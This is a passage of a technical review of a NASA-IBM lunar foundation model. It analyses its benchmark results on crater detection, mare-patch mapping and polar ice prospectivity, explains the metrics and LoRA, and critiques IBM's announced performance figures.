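The training settings differed between models. In the crater tests, the lunar model's learning rate was multiplied by 0.65 at each step down from the last encoder layer, so the first of the 12 layers learned at 0.65¹¹, or about 0.9%, of the last layer's rate. This protects what the early layers learned in pretraining. The baselines and controls used one higher rate for all layers.

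Fraccaro and colleagues describe the lunar model's training recipe as standard for vision transformers pretrained as masked autoencoders. The ViT-B baseline is also such a network, but they trained it with a flat learning rate. Different settings are easier to justify for the randomly initialized network, which has no pretrained weights to preserve. They took the baselines' settings from common practice and report no search for better ones, although TerraTorch includes a tool for such searches. For Prithvi-EO-2.0, the developers had tried ten settings per model and dataset. Some of the lunar model's lead could therefore come from better-suited training settings, an effect that repeating a run with five seeds cannot detect.

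### How average precision works

A crater detector draws a box around each crater it finds and gives the box a confidence score. The usual measure of its performance is average precision (AP), which the following steps calculate:

1. Choose a minimum IoU, such as 0.50. A box is correct if its overlap with a marked crater reaches that value, and only one box can claim each crater.
2. Sort the boxes from most to least confident.
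3. Go down the list. At each correct box, note the precision so far, which is the share of boxes up to that point that are correct.
4. Add up these values and divide by the number of marked craters, so that every missed crater counts as zero.

Suppose a tile has four craters and the detector draws five boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 3/4. The detector missed the fourth crater, which counts as 0, so AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Standard software smooths the precision values slightly before averaging them.

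AP@50 uses a minimum IoU of 0.50, and AP@75 uses 0.75. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over ten thresholds:

mAP = (AP@50 + AP@55 + … + AP@95) / 10

The stricter thresholds are hard to meet for small objects. The median crater in the 100-metre test is about 16 pixels wide. If a box of the right size is 3 pixels too far to one side, the overlap is 13 × 16 = 208 pixels, the union is 304 and the IoU is 0.68, which is enough for AP@50 but not for AP@75. Even a one-pixel error gives an IoU of 0.88, which fails the two strictest thresholds. A detector with an mAP of 0.25 can therefore find more than a quarter of the craters.

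### Craters at 100 metres per pixel

The labels for the first test come from the Robbins catalogue, a hand-made global database of 2,033,574 craters that is intended to be nearly complete down to a diameter of 1 to 2 km. Patil and colleagues chose 1,000 WAC tiles from the zones held out of pretraining, all with the Sun 10° to 30° above the horizon, so that shadows make the rims easier to see. They converted each catalogued crater into a box and split the tiles into 800 for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing. The tiles contain an average of 114 craters each.

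Each encoder fed a Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions likely to contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. The team trained every model on all 800 tiles and, separately, on half of them. The table shows scores averaged over five runs.

| Model | mAP, half the tiles | AP@75, half | mAP, all tiles | AP@75, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.199 | 0.157 | 0.215 | 0.176 |
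| ViT-B | 0.217 | 0.167 | 0.226 | 0.179 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.230 | 0.183 | 0.240 | 0.201 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.231 | 0.186 | 0.242 | 0.203 |
| Lunar model, random weights | 0.220 | 0.178 | 0.229 | 0.189 |
| Lunar model, full fine-tuning | 0.254 | 0.221 | 0.254 | 0.217 |
| Lunar model, LoRA | 0.254 | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.226 |

The lunar model had its clearest success of the three tests here, beating every baseline at both training sizes. With full fine-tuning, the pretrained model's mAP was 16% higher than that of a copy that started untrained when both used half the tiles, and 11% higher when both used all of them.

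The lead is also much larger than the variation between runs. A rough check divides the difference between two averages by its standard error,

standard error = √( (s₁² + s₂²) / 5 )

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations over five runs. With half the tiles, the lunar model led SwinV2-B by 0.0228, and the standard deviations were 0.0018 and 0.0027. The standard error is 0.0015, so the lead is about 16 times as large.

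The network's design also contributes. With random weights, the lunar model did about as well as ViT-B with its ImageNet pretraining. Patch size may be one reason. The lunar model used patches of 8 by 8 pixels here, whereas the public version of this ViT-B normally uses patches of 16 by 16, which are as wide as the median crater.

The absolute scores are harder to interpret because the catalogue lists only some of the craters smaller than 1 km. When a model finds an unlisted crater, the detection counts as a false alarm.

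The test tiles may also overlap with the training tiles. Fraccaro and colleagues describe separating the training and test areas for their 1-metre crater set, but not for this one. A thousand tiles of 51.2 by 51.2 km have a combined area of 2.6 million square kilometres, and the held-out zones cover only about 3.8 million, a tenth of the Moon's surface. Dividing the tiles at random would therefore put some craters in both sets, which would raise all the models' scores but probably not change their order much.

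None of the baselines is a dedicated crater detector. *Vision-Language Model for Accurate Crater Detection* (2026) presents one, a version of OWLv2 fine-tuned on lunar images. OWLv2 is a large model that detects objects in ordinary photographs. A comparison with such a detector would better show whether scientists should switch to the lunar model.

### The announced 19% gain

IBM (2026) announced that at this resolution the model "outperforms SwinV2-B by nearly 19% using just half the training data". Engadget and The Next Web repeated the claim in similar words. The wording suggests that the lunar model had half as many labelled tiles as SwinV2-B and still outperformed it by nearly 19%.

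In the published scores, the figure instead matches the lunar model's lead over SwinV2-B in AP@75 when both models train on half the tiles (0.2213 / 0.1862 = 1.189). The next table gives the lunar model's relative lead over SwinV2-B for each measure and pairing under full fine-tuning.

| Measure | Both with half the tiles | Lunar model with half, SwinV2-B with all | Both with all the tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
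| AP@50 | 4.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| AP@75 | 18.9% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| mAP | 9.9% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

IBM's figure is the largest of the nine. On mAP, the main measure in both papers, the lunar model's gain over SwinV2-B is about 10% with equal data and 5% when SwinV2-B has twice as much. With all the tiles, LoRA does better than full fine-tuning and brings the lead to 6.7% on mAP and 11.6% on AP@75.

AP@75 is still a sensible measure for this task because planetary scientists estimate the age of a surface by counting its craters by size, which requires accurate diameters as well as detections. The lunar model's lead is much larger on AP@75 than on AP@50, which suggests its main advantage is fitting boxes closely to crater rims.

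The claim also reflects a real saving in labels, since the lunar model did better with 400 tiles than SwinV2-B did with 800. Doubling the number of tiles helped SwinV2-B but made no difference to the fully fine-tuned lunar model. However, 400 tiles contain about 46,000 marked craters, far more than most lunar scientists would have for a new task. The team did not repeat this test with 10 or 50 tiles, where a foundation model should be most useful.

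### Craters at 1 metre per pixel

A complete catalogue of large craters already exists, so a detector for small ones would be more useful. IBM Research reports that NASA wants to document the remaining smaller craters, especially at the poles. Small craters also matter when choosing a landing site.

People had to label the craters for this test from scratch. They used NAC images of six sites that LRO has photographed repeatedly, including the Apollo 17 landing site and the place where an Apollo 15 rocket stage hit the Moon. They drew circles around the craters in 35 square study areas, each about a kilometre across. They marked each area in two rounds, and the team merged the results and removed duplicates.

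The two papers disagree about what came out of this work.

| | Patil and colleagues | Fraccaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 408 | 766 |
| Marked craters | 57,611 | 97,104 |
| Training, validation and test tiles | 289 / 56 / 63 | 645 / 59 / 62 |

Both papers nevertheless report identical scores for ResNet-50 and SwinV2-B, down to the fourth decimal place of the standard deviation. Separate runs on different datasets would not match that closely, so the scores probably come from one set of runs, and at least one paper describes a different version of the data from the one used. Anyone reproducing the results will need to know which version the team used.

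| Model | mAP | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.155 | 0.009 |
| Lunar model, LoRA | 0.154 | 0.010 |
| DaViT-B | 0.150 | 0.010 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.146 | 0.006 |
| Lunar model, full fine-tuning | 0.146 | 0.026 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.141 | 0.004 |
| Lunar model, random weights | 0.127 | 0.015 |

The lunar model has no lead here. Fraccaro and colleagues treat the top models as equal because their scores lie within one another's standard deviations. Pretraining seems to have helped the lunar model, since the version fine-tuned with LoRA scored 21% higher than the copy without pretraining, but pretraining on photographs helped SwinV2-B at least as much.

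All the scores are low, partly because of the labels. Some sites have images at 5 metres per pixel, which look blurred beside the others. On some tiles the annotators marked only craters at least 10 metres across, so a model that correctly finds a smaller one there loses points unless the scoring allows for it. Patil and colleagues recommend making that allowance.

The lunar model may also have had an advantage over the baselines, because it very likely saw unlabelled images of some of the six sites during pretraining. The sites lie in six different map zones, and Patil and colleagues assigned zones to training, validation and testing at random. If each zone had an 80% chance of going to training, the chance that none of the six did is 0.2⁶, or less than 0.01%. The model saw no crater labels during pretraining, so this data leakage is mild, but the model could do worse at a completely new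 site.

IBM fairly describes the accuracy as comparable to SwinV2-B's. It also says the lunar model is more efficient and costs less to fine-tune, but Fraccaro and colleagues report no training times or memory use for these tests. LoRA trains far fewer weights, but each image still has to pass through the whole encoder, which takes a lot of computation when the patches are small. Users could also apply LoRA to SwinV2-B, which the team did not try.

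The model had another test when a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket hit the Moon on 5 August 2026. Juan Bernabé-Moreno told Engadget that the model identified the new crater on its first attempt, although it closely overlaps an old one. This is encouraging because overlapping craters are hard to detect. But the detectors in the published tests have only one class, "crater", so recognising this one as new presumably required a comparison with earlier maps. A single success also doesn't show how many false alarms the model would give in a search of the whole Moon for fresh impacts.

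### Outlining irregular mare patches

Lunar volcanism is thought to have died down about a billion years ago, but irregular mare patches may be much younger. Michael Barker, who co-led the project for NASA, told IBM Research that their ages "remain a matter of great debate" and that knowing their distribution and properties would help settle it. The patches range from tens of metres to about 5 km across. Their edges are faint and uneven, so the model has to mark individual pixels rather than draw a box around each patch.

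Fraccaro and colleagues started with a published catalogue of 2,623 outlines. Ordinary NAC images have position errors, so the team shifted some outlines by hand to match the ground. It also dropped about 100 that were too large for a 256-metre tile. The final set has 100 tiles for training, 20 for validation and 10 for testing. Each encoder fed a U-Net-style output network, and training ran for 600 passes through the data. The team also tested two networks designed for this kind of task, DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer.

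| Model | IoU of the patches | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar model, frozen encoder | 0.571 | 0.011 |
| Lunar model, full fine-tuning | 0.569 | 0.011 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.569 | 0.018 |
| DaViT-B | 0.562 | 0.006 |
| Lunar model, LoRA | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.556 | 0.016 |
| ViT-B | 0.554 | 0.037 |
| SegFormer | 0.548 | 0.010 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 0.515 | 0.018 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.473 | 0.011 |
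| ResNet-50, random weights | 0.350 | 0.032 |
| Lunar model, random weights | 0.314 | 0.075 |

The pretrained versions of the lunar model scored between 0.559 and 0.571, while the copy without pretraining scored 0.314. 100 labelled tiles are too few for a transformer to learn from scratch what edges and textures look like. Fraccaro and colleagues conclude that pretraining is essential for this task, and the evidence supports this conclusion.

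ViT-B, which has an encoder of the same size but was pretrained only on photographs, came within 0.02 of the best lunar result, a gap smaller than ViT-B's own standard deviation. This result therefore does not show that pretraining on lunar images is essential. A network may learn enough about texture and edges for this task from any large and varied set of images. On the 100-metre craters, however, the lunar model clearly beat all the networks trained on photographs.

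In the published examples, the models' outlines look very similar. The lunar model tends to mark slightly larger areas, and in one case it finds parts of a patch that the baselines miss. Fraccaro and colleagues point out that marking larger areas could also produce more false positives.

### The announced 3% gain

IBM reported that the lunar model captures the extent of these features 3% better than SwinV2-B, using "imperfect labels". The frozen version of the model comes closest to that figure, scoring 0.5709 against SwinV2-B's 0.5555, a gain of 2.8%. Full fine-tuning gives a gain of 2.5% and LoRA 0.7%.

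SwinV2-B was the strongest baseline in both crater tests, so it was a natural choice for comparison there. In this test it came third of six, behind ConvNeXtV2-B and DaViT-B. The frozen lunar model beat ConvNeXtV2-B by 0.0022, or 0.4%, while the LoRA version did worse than ConvNeXtV2-B.

By the same rough check as before, the lead over SwinV2-B is 1.8 times its standard error, which is at best weak evidence of a real difference. The lead over ConvNeXtV2-B is only 0.2 times its standard error and is indistinguishable from chance.

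Even this check is too generous, because all five runs use the same ten test tiles. The standard deviation reflects the random choices in training but not the choice of test tiles. The ten tiles cover about two thirds of a square kilometre. If the score were a simple average over tiles, a change of 0.05 in one tile's IoU would shift it by 0.005, more than twice the lead over ConvNeXtV2-B. Fraccaro and colleagues list the small test sets among the work's limitations and describe the leading models as comparable.

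### How much of the encoder to retrain

Someone adapting the encoder to a new lunar task has to decide how many of its weights to train. The table compares the three options on these tests, using all the training tiles. The task's output network is added to the encoder and is trainable in every case.

| | Trainable encoder weights | Craters at 100 m, mAP | Craters at 1 m, mAP | Mare patches, IoU |
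|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | About 86 million | 0.254 ± 0.003 | 0.146 ± 0.026 | 0.569 ± 0.011 |
| LoRA | About 2.4 million | 0.258 ± 0.002 | 0.154 ± 0.010 | 0.559 ± 0.014 |
| Frozen encoder | None | 0.187 ± 0.002 | 0.130 ± 0.004 | 0.571 ± 0.011 |

The LoRA figure follows from the size of the added matrices. To a layer's weight matrix W, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (α / r) × B × A

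For a layer with n inputs and m outputs, A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns, where r is the rank. Together they have r × (n + m) trainable weights. Fraccaro and colleagues used r = 16 and α = 32, so the software doubles the product before adding it.

They applied LoRA to the attention layers, which let tokens exchange information, and to the small two-layer network that then processes each token separately. The counts below are for one block of a standard ViT-B, where each token is a vector of 768 numbers.

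| Layer | Inputs and outputs | Original weights | LoRA weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, input | 768 to 2,304 | 1,769,472 | 49,152 |
| Attention, output | 768 to 768 | 589,824 | 24,576 |
| Token network, first layer | 768 to 3,072 | 2,359,296 | 61,440 |
| Token network, second layer | 3,072 to 768 | 2,359,296 | 61,440 |
| Total | | 7,077,888 | 196,608 |

Across twelve blocks, LoRA trains 12 × 196,608 = 2,359,296 weights, equal to 2.7% of the encoder's 86 million, which implies that about 97% stay frozen. IBM Research says that LoRA left 90% of the base model's weights frozen. Its figure may be lower because it also counts the output network.

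LoRA saves memory during training because it trains fewer weights, and the optimiser stores two running averages for each one. It also makes a fine-tuned model easier to share. At four bytes per weight, the adapters for one task take up about 9 megabytes, compared with 344 for a complete copy of the encoder.

LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on both crater tests, and its results varied less from run to run. At 1 metre per pixel, full fine-tuning averaged 0.146 with a standard deviation of 0.026, so a user who trains only once could easily get a poor model.

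Freezing the encoder worked on the mare patches but failed on the craters, where it scored below all the ImageNet baselines at 100 metres. Fraccaro and colleagues attribute the mare result to the small number of labels. A network with many trainable weights can memorise 100 tiles, and freezing the encoder prevents most of that. But the frozen version beat full fine-tuning by only 0.0016, so the safest reading is that it does equally well with much less computation.

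On craters, having few weights to train is no longer an advantage of freezing the encoder, since the training tiles contain more than 90,000 labelled examples. The task also requires more precise positions than the encoder learned in pretraining, where each code stood for a patch 16 pixels wide. Predicting a code required a rough idea of the patch's contents, but not the position of a rim to within a pixel or two. The scores fit this explanation. At 100 metres, freezing the encoder lowered AP@50 by 26% compared with full fine-tuning, and lowered AP@75, which depends more on exact position, by 39%.

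The unfamiliar patch grid may also hurt the frozen encoder, which cannot adapt to it. Pretraining used 16 by 16 patches per image layer, while the tests on mare patches and 1-metre craters use 32 by 32 and the 100-metre crater test uses 64 by 64. The frozen encoder trailed LoRA by 16% in the 1-metre crater test and by 28% in the 100-metre one. But the grid cannot be the whole explanation, because the frozen encoder performed adequately on the mare patches with a 32 by 32 grid.

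Fraccaro and colleagues recommend LoRA as the default and full fine-tuning for tasks with few labels. The choice of LoRA as the default is well supported. The recommendation for tasks with few labels is based on the ice test, where full fine-tuning was clearly best, and on the mare patches, where it differed from LoRA by less than the variation between runs. The version that trained no encoder weights did just as well on the mare patches. Training more weights when there are fewer labels also goes against the usual advice.

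With about a hundred labelled tiles, it is sensible to try the frozen encoder first, because it needs the least compute, then LoRA, and full fine-tuning only if LoRA falls short. The choice should be based on scores on validation tiles. Fraccaro and colleagues report test scores for all three versions of the lunar model but only one version of each baseline. Quoting the best of the three for each task, as the announcement appears to do for its volcanic figure, therefore favours the lunar model.

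## What the ice test measures

The lunar model's widest lead over the baselines came in the fourth test, on ice near the poles. Nobody knows exactly where the ice is, so nobody can mark the correct answers by hand. The test instead uses ice prospectivity, a calculated score from 0 to 1 for how favourable a place is for ice.

### Evidence for ice at the poles

Water is expensive to carry to the Moon. The US Geological Survey (USGS) says astronauts could purify lunar ice for drinking or split it into hydrogen and oxygen, the main ingredients of some rocket fuels.

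The Sun stays so low at the Moon's poles that some crater floors never receive direct sunlight. *Lunar Resources* (2014), a review, gives surface temperatures below 40 K (−233 °C) for these cold traps. Ice could survive there for billions of years, but the cold does not prove that any arrived.

Lunar Prospector's neutron data provide indirect evidence of ice. *The spatial distribution of polar hydrogen deposits on the Moon* (2008) found statistical evidence in these data that hydrogen is concentrated in permanently shadowed ground, with stronger evidence in the north than in the south. However, hydrogen also occurs in forms other than water ice, and the neutron measurements are coarse. One pixel of SomBench's hydrogen map covers about 3,900 pixels of its ice-prospectivity map.

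The most direct measurement of lunar ice comes from a single place, Cabeus, a shadowed crater near the south pole. NASA crashed its LCROSS spacecraft there in 2009 and measured 5.6% water ice by weight in the soil, with an uncertainty of 2.9 percentage points. Infrared observations also suggest ice on the surface of some shadowed areas but cannot show what lies underneath.

Radar can reach below the surface, but rough, blocky ground can produce echoes similar to those from ice. IBM Research is therefore too definite when it writes that a NASA radar on India's Chandrayaan-1 spacecraft "detected ice in 40 small craters" near the north pole, an estimated 600 million metric tons of water. Patil and colleagues warn against using SomBench's radar layer on its own to detect ice.

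*A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators* (2026) still described the precise distribution, form and abundance of the ice as unknown, so there is no map of confirmed ice on which to train or test a model.

### How the prospectivity score works

*Prospectivity modeling of the NASA VIPER landing site at Mons Mouton* (Coyan, Siegler and colleagues, 2025) maps where ice is most likely in the top metre of soil. The map is for VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for ice near the Moon's south pole. Geologists use similar maps on Earth to decide where to drill or mine.

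The score combines eight layers:

- the maximum surface temperature and the depth at which ice would be stable
- areas of permanent shadow, the distance to the nearest one and their density in the surroundings
- slope, aspect and curvature.

According to USGS, the team chose fuzzy logic because data on the poles are scarce. In fuzzy logic, a statement such as "this place is cold enough" can have any value from 0 to 1, instead of being only true or false as in ordinary logic. Experts choose a curve that converts each measurement into such a value and a rule for combining the values.

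A simplified example with three layers and invented curves shows how this works:

1. Temperature scores 1 at 100 K or below and 0 at 200 K or above, with a straight line between them. A place that reaches 120 K scores 0.8.
2. Ice-stability depth scores 1 at the surface and 0 at one metre. A depth of half a metre scores 0.5.
3. Distance scores 1 at the edge of a permanent shadow and 0 at 5 km. A distance of 500 metres scores 0.9.

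One common way to combine such values is the gamma rule:

score = (a × b × c)^(1 − γ) × (1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c))^γ

Here a, b and c are the three values, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that the experts choose. The first bracket is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the second is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.99. With γ = 0.5, the score is √0.36 × √0.99, or about 0.60.

For the same evidence, a stricter rule that takes the lowest of the three values would give 0.50, and simple multiplication would give 0.36. A score of 0.60 therefore ranks a place against others under one set of expert assumptions and does not mean a 60% chance of ice. Coyan and colleagues designed their map so that they could adjust it as VIPER's measurements came in.

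None of the eight layers measures water, and the hydrogen and radar maps are not among them. The slope, aspect and curvature layers come from an elevation map, the shadow layers from calculating which ground the Sun can reach, and the two temperature layers from a thermal model calibrated with Diviner data, so the layers contain much of the same information.

The score also doesn't measure the form or amount of the ice. *Prospectivity Modeling of the NASA VIPER Landing Site at Mons Mouton* (Cowing, 2025) reproduces a diagram from the study showing several possible forms, including solid chunks, ice between soil particles and a thin frost on the grains. Water could be much easier for a base to extract from some of these forms than from others.

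### Results on the test patches

For SomBench, Patil and colleagues used a version of the prospectivity map covering the area within 10 degrees of latitude of each pole. They cut it into patches of 256 by 256 pixels, with each patch about 61 km across. The models learned to reproduce the score at every pixel from the eight layers, with 108 patches for training and 25 for testing. The two papers give 23 and 24 validation patches, and with either count the total falls short of the 162 patches that Patil and colleagues report.

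The table gives averages over five runs.

| Model | RMSE (lower is better) | Standard deviation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar model, full fine-tuning | 0.0293 | 0.0013 | 0.988 |
| Lunar model, LoRA | 0.0330 | 0.0005 | 0.985 |
| Lunar model, frozen encoder | 0.0357 | 0.0007 | 0.983 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.0377 | 0.0004 | 0.981 |
| Lunar model, random weights | 0.0397 | 0.0004 | 0.979 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.0439 | 0.0008 | 0.974 |
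| ConvNeXt-B | 0.0442 | 0.0008 | 0.974 |
| DaViT-B | 0.0469 | 0.0007 | 0.970 |
| ResNet-50, random weights | 0.0695 | 0.0007 | 0.935 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0788 | 0.0004 | 0.916 |
| ViT-B | 0.0917 | 0.0009 | 0.887 |

With full fine-tuning, the lunar model beats SwinV2-B by 0.0084, about 14 times the standard error of the difference between runs. Even with its encoder frozen, it does better than every baseline.

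Most of the models do very well. The published RMSE and R² values imply that the true scores in the test patches have a standard deviation of about 0.27, which is the RMSE a model would get by always predicting the average. SwinV2-B's RMSE is 86% lower than that, and the lunar model's is 89% lower.

The training set is also larger than the number of patches suggests, because every pixel is labelled. The 108 patches contain 108 × 256 × 256, or about 7.1 million, labelled pixels. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so they provide far less information than 7.1 million independent examples would. The mare-patch test has nearly as many labelled pixels, since its 100 training tiles are also 256 by 256 pixels.

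Fraccaro and colleagues recommend full fine-tuning when labels are few, partly because it did best on this test. But full fine-tuning had no clear advantage on the mare patches, so unfamiliar inputs explain the ice result at least as well as scarce labels do. In pretraining, the model received slope and aspect as images but ice-stability depth only as a tile average. It had to learn to use most of the polar layers during fine-tuning, which may require larger changes to the encoder than LoRA allows.

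### Architecture and pretraining

The lunar model also takes in the data differently from the baselines. It turns each data layer into its own set of tokens, so the encoder can compare, for example, the temperature in one place with the shadow in another. The baselines receive all the data layers stacked together, like the colour channels of a photograph, and mix them in their first network layer.

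The randomly initialised copy of the lunar model helps to separate the effects of this design and of pretraining. Its RMSE was 0.0397, lower than that of five of the six networks pretrained on photographs. ViT-B, which has an encoder of the same size, had more than twice the error. Since the copy had no pretraining, its advantage must come from how it handles the inputs and from other design differences, such as its small patches.

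Pretraining on lunar data then lowered the error by 26%, from 0.0397 to 0.0293. This put the lunar model ahead of SwinV2-B, which had beaten the untrained copy by 5%. Training settings may account for a small part of the 26%, because only the pretrained version used lower learning rates for its earlier layers.

Using separate tokens for each layer requires more computation. Each layer has 1,024 tokens, so eight layers have 8,192, and relating them all to one another takes 64 times as many comparisons as for a single stacked image. Fraccaro and colleagues do not report how much longer the lunar model took to train or run on this task.

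The baselines might also have done better with a different set-up. ResNet-50 had a lower error when it started from random weights than when it started from weights pretrained on photographs, but the team did not test SwinV2-B from random weights. The team also did not report a version of SwinV2-B that processes each layer separately and merges the results, which would be a fairer comparison with the lunar model's design.

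It is not entirely clear how the baselines combined the layers. Fraccaro and colleagues describe stacking them at the input, while Patil and colleagues describe combining the networks' features later, in a "multimodal fusion decoder". Yet both papers report the same scores for ResNet-50 and SwinV2-B. The released code should show which description is right.

### Adding one layer at a time

In a second experiment, the team started with slope and aspect and added the other layers one by one, in an order that lunar scientists considered most useful. The table gives the RMSE of the lunar model and ConvNeXt-B, averaged over three runs.

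| Layers | ConvNeXt-B | Lunar model |
|---|---|---|
| Slope and aspect | 0.208 | 0.198 |
| + Ice-stability depth | 0.061 | 0.043 |
| + Maximum temperature | 0.052 | 0.041 |
| + Permanent shadow | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| + Density of shadowed areas | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| + Distance to shadow | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| + Curvature | 0.044 | 0.029 |

The lunar model was as accurate with three layers as ConvNeXt-B was with all eight. Fraccaro and colleagues regard this as evidence that pretraining helps even with few inputs. But the experiment did not include the untrained copy, so the advantage could come from the model's design. SwinV2-B, a stronger baseline than ConvNeXt-B, also had a lower error with eight layers than the lunar model had with three.

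Adding ice-stability depth cuts the lunar model's error by 78%, far more than any other addition. The next four layers add little, probably because shadow and temperature already determine much of the depth at which ice is stable. Curvature then lowers the error by another 28%. The formula for the score includes curvature, and the earlier layers apparently did not give the models enough information to reproduce its effect. The improvement therefore does not mean that curvature is a better guide to ice than permanent shadow.

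These results also limit how much work the model could save. A network that estimated prospectivity from terrain alone would let scientists skip the thermal simulation, which IBM Research describes as slow and expensive. But with only slope and aspect, the error is about 0.2, and the layer that reduces it most comes from such a simulation.

### What a good score can show

The test can be criticized as circular, because Coyan and colleagues had already written down a formula that calculates the score from the eight layers. Applied to the same layers, the formula would reproduce the score without training and with almost no error apart from rounding and resampling. The test includes no simple baseline of this kind, such as a small network that processes one pixel at a time.

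A model can also reproduce the score perfectly and be wrong about the ice. Suppose two craters have identical values in all eight layers, but only one contains ice. The formula gives both the same score, and a model that correctly gave them different scores would lose points. Their histories could explain the difference. The University of Colorado Boulder describes research suggesting that water built up slowly over billions of years. If so, how long a crater has been in shadow may affect whether it has ice, and none of the eight layers includes that.

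Still, the test is worth having. There is no map of confirmed ice, so the alternative is to leave out the polar task, and the score at least reflects what specialists think is relevant. The test measures whether a model can combine layers that are mostly new to it, which many lunar problems will require. Once rovers have collected real measurements, scientists will have no ready-made formula linking them to the orbital maps and will have to learn the relationship from a limited number of samples. An encoder that handles many layers well could be valuable for that work.

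The test also shows how well the models preserve detail. In the published examples, the lunar model draws sharper edges around shadowed areas than ConvNeXt-B, which blurs them. Sharper edges are useful because conditions can change over a short distance at the edge of a shadow. But there are only a few examples, and none includes SwinV2-B.

The results support the claim that the lunar model is good at combining map layers, but they are not evidence that it can find ice. Fraccaro and colleagues do not report comparing its predictions with the hydrogen map, which was not used in the score. That comparison would be coarse, but it would be a first step towards such evidence because it would involve a measurement related to water.

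### The announced 22% and 23% gains

IBM announced that the model reduced the error "in identifying areas with high potential for lunar ice up to 22%" compared with SwinV2-B. IBM gives RMSE as the measure, and the 22% matches the result for full fine-tuning. The table compares all three versions of the lunar model with SwinV2-B. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, without squaring them.

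| Version of the lunar model | Reduction in RMSE | Reduction in MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 22% | 23% |
| LoRA | 12% | 12% |
| Frozen encoder | 5% | 4% |

The summary at the top of the same press release gives a higher figure, saying the model exceeds widely used methods "by up to 23%" on features including potential ice deposits, craters and volcanic formations. IBM does not explain this number, which may come from the 23% reduction in MAE. The largest gain IBM announced on the other tasks is 19%.

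IBM Research gives a more misleading account. The LoRA version reduced the error by only about 12%, but IBM reports the 22% gain after explaining that the researchers fine-tuned the model with LoRA, so a reader would naturally conclude that LoRA produced that gain.

The model received a stack of maps and estimated a score for every pixel. The 22% reduction means that the typical difference between its estimates and the calculated scores fell from about 0.038 to 0.029. The article also describes the task as "identifying from an unfamiliar image whether a dark polar crater might contain ice", and the result as a lower "error rate". This wording misleadingly suggests that the model made yes-or-no decisions about craters and got some wrong.

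Headlines can omit the distinction between ice and favourable conditions for ice. CP24 titled its report *IBM, NASA launch AI model to help map ice, craters on Moon*. The press release is more precise, referring to "potential" ice deposits and to where ice "may be present".

### Measurements on the surface

Only measurements on the ground can show whether places with high scores contain more ice. *A Practical Framework of Key Performance Indicators* proposes a team of robots in which scouts search with spectral cameras, neutron spectrometers and ground-penetrating radar, and others then examine promising sites with lasers and mass spectrometers. A neutron spectrometer can detect buried hydrogen as a rover drives, radar can show layers below the surface, and a mass spectrometer can identify water in a sample.

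VIPER combines several of these methods, with a neutron spectrometer, a near-infrared spectrometer, a mass spectrometer and a drill. NASA plans to sample four kinds of ground that differ in the depth and temperature at which ice could survive, which would directly test one of the score's main assumptions. For a fair test, the rover would also have to drill where the score is low, because finding ice while drilling only at high-scoring sites would not show that the map can tell good sites from bad ones.

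USGS lists the bases of the Jaci, Masina and Dawa craters among the most promising places near the landing site. *The Relevance of the VIPER Mission to NASA's Artemis Human Exploration* (Heldmann, Colaprete and colleagues, 2026) gives the main mission area as about 5 by 4 km. That is about 350 pixels of the prospectivity map, or 0.5% of a single patch. VIPER could therefore test whether the rules work around Mons Mouton, but it could not confirm them for the north pole or most of the south.

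The rover has not yet flown. A March 2026 version of *VIPER (rover)* lists a landing in 2027, with Blue Origin as the contractor and its New Glenn as the launch rocket. Coyan and colleagues intend to use the mission's results to refine their map and extend it across the poles. The lunar model would then need fine-tuning on the new scores, because the version tested in 2026 was trained on scores that reflected the team's assumptions before the rover had measured anything.

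## How the lunar model compares with others

Fraccaro and colleagues compared the lunar model with networks pretrained on photographs or started from random weights, but not with other lunar foundation models. Three more appeared in 2026. LunarFM comes from the LunarLab of the Frontier Development Lab, a partnership between the Luxembourg Space Agency, the European Space Resources Innovation Centre and the company Trillium Technologies. Two researchers at the Finnish Meteorological Institute and the German Climate Computing Centre built Moonstone, and a team from three Chinese universities built Luniris.

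| | LunarFM | Moonstone | Luniris | NASA-IBM lunar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Announced January 2026, paper in July | July 2026 | November 2026 | September 2026 |
| Input | 18 channels | 28 channels | 30 channels | 9 image layers and 36 single values |
| Pixel size | About 135 m | 237 m | 237 m | 1 m and 100 m |
| Area | 70°S to 70°N | Whole Moon, with large gaps beyond 70° | Whole Moon, with gaps | Whole Moon at 100 m, under 1% at 1 m |
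| Pretraining task | Predict hidden pixels | Predict hidden pixels | Predict hidden pixels | Predict codes for patches |
| Final training run | 3 H100s, hours not published | About 40 H100-hours | 4 H100s, hours not published | About 1,100 H100-hours |
| Tests | Minerals, rock units | Its own six tasks | Moonstone's tasks and SomBench | SomBench |
| Public release | Announced, but hard to confirm | Weights, code and data | None announced | Weights, code and data |

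### Which model came first

In a press release dated 14 January 2026, *Talking to the Moon*, Trillium Technologies calls LunarFM the "first AI foundation model dedicated to lunar exploration and resource prospecting". The NASA-IBM team had already presented Soma, the forerunner of its own model, at the 2025 meeting of the American Geophysical Union (Zadrozny and Wittmann, 2025, *Soma foundation model for multi modal lunar science using LRO datasets*). Another group had trained a transformer on NAC images in 2025, but only for a handful of Apollo sites and mainly to predict elevation. LunarFM therefore has a good claim to be the first broad lunar model announced to the public, but it was not the first to be presented.

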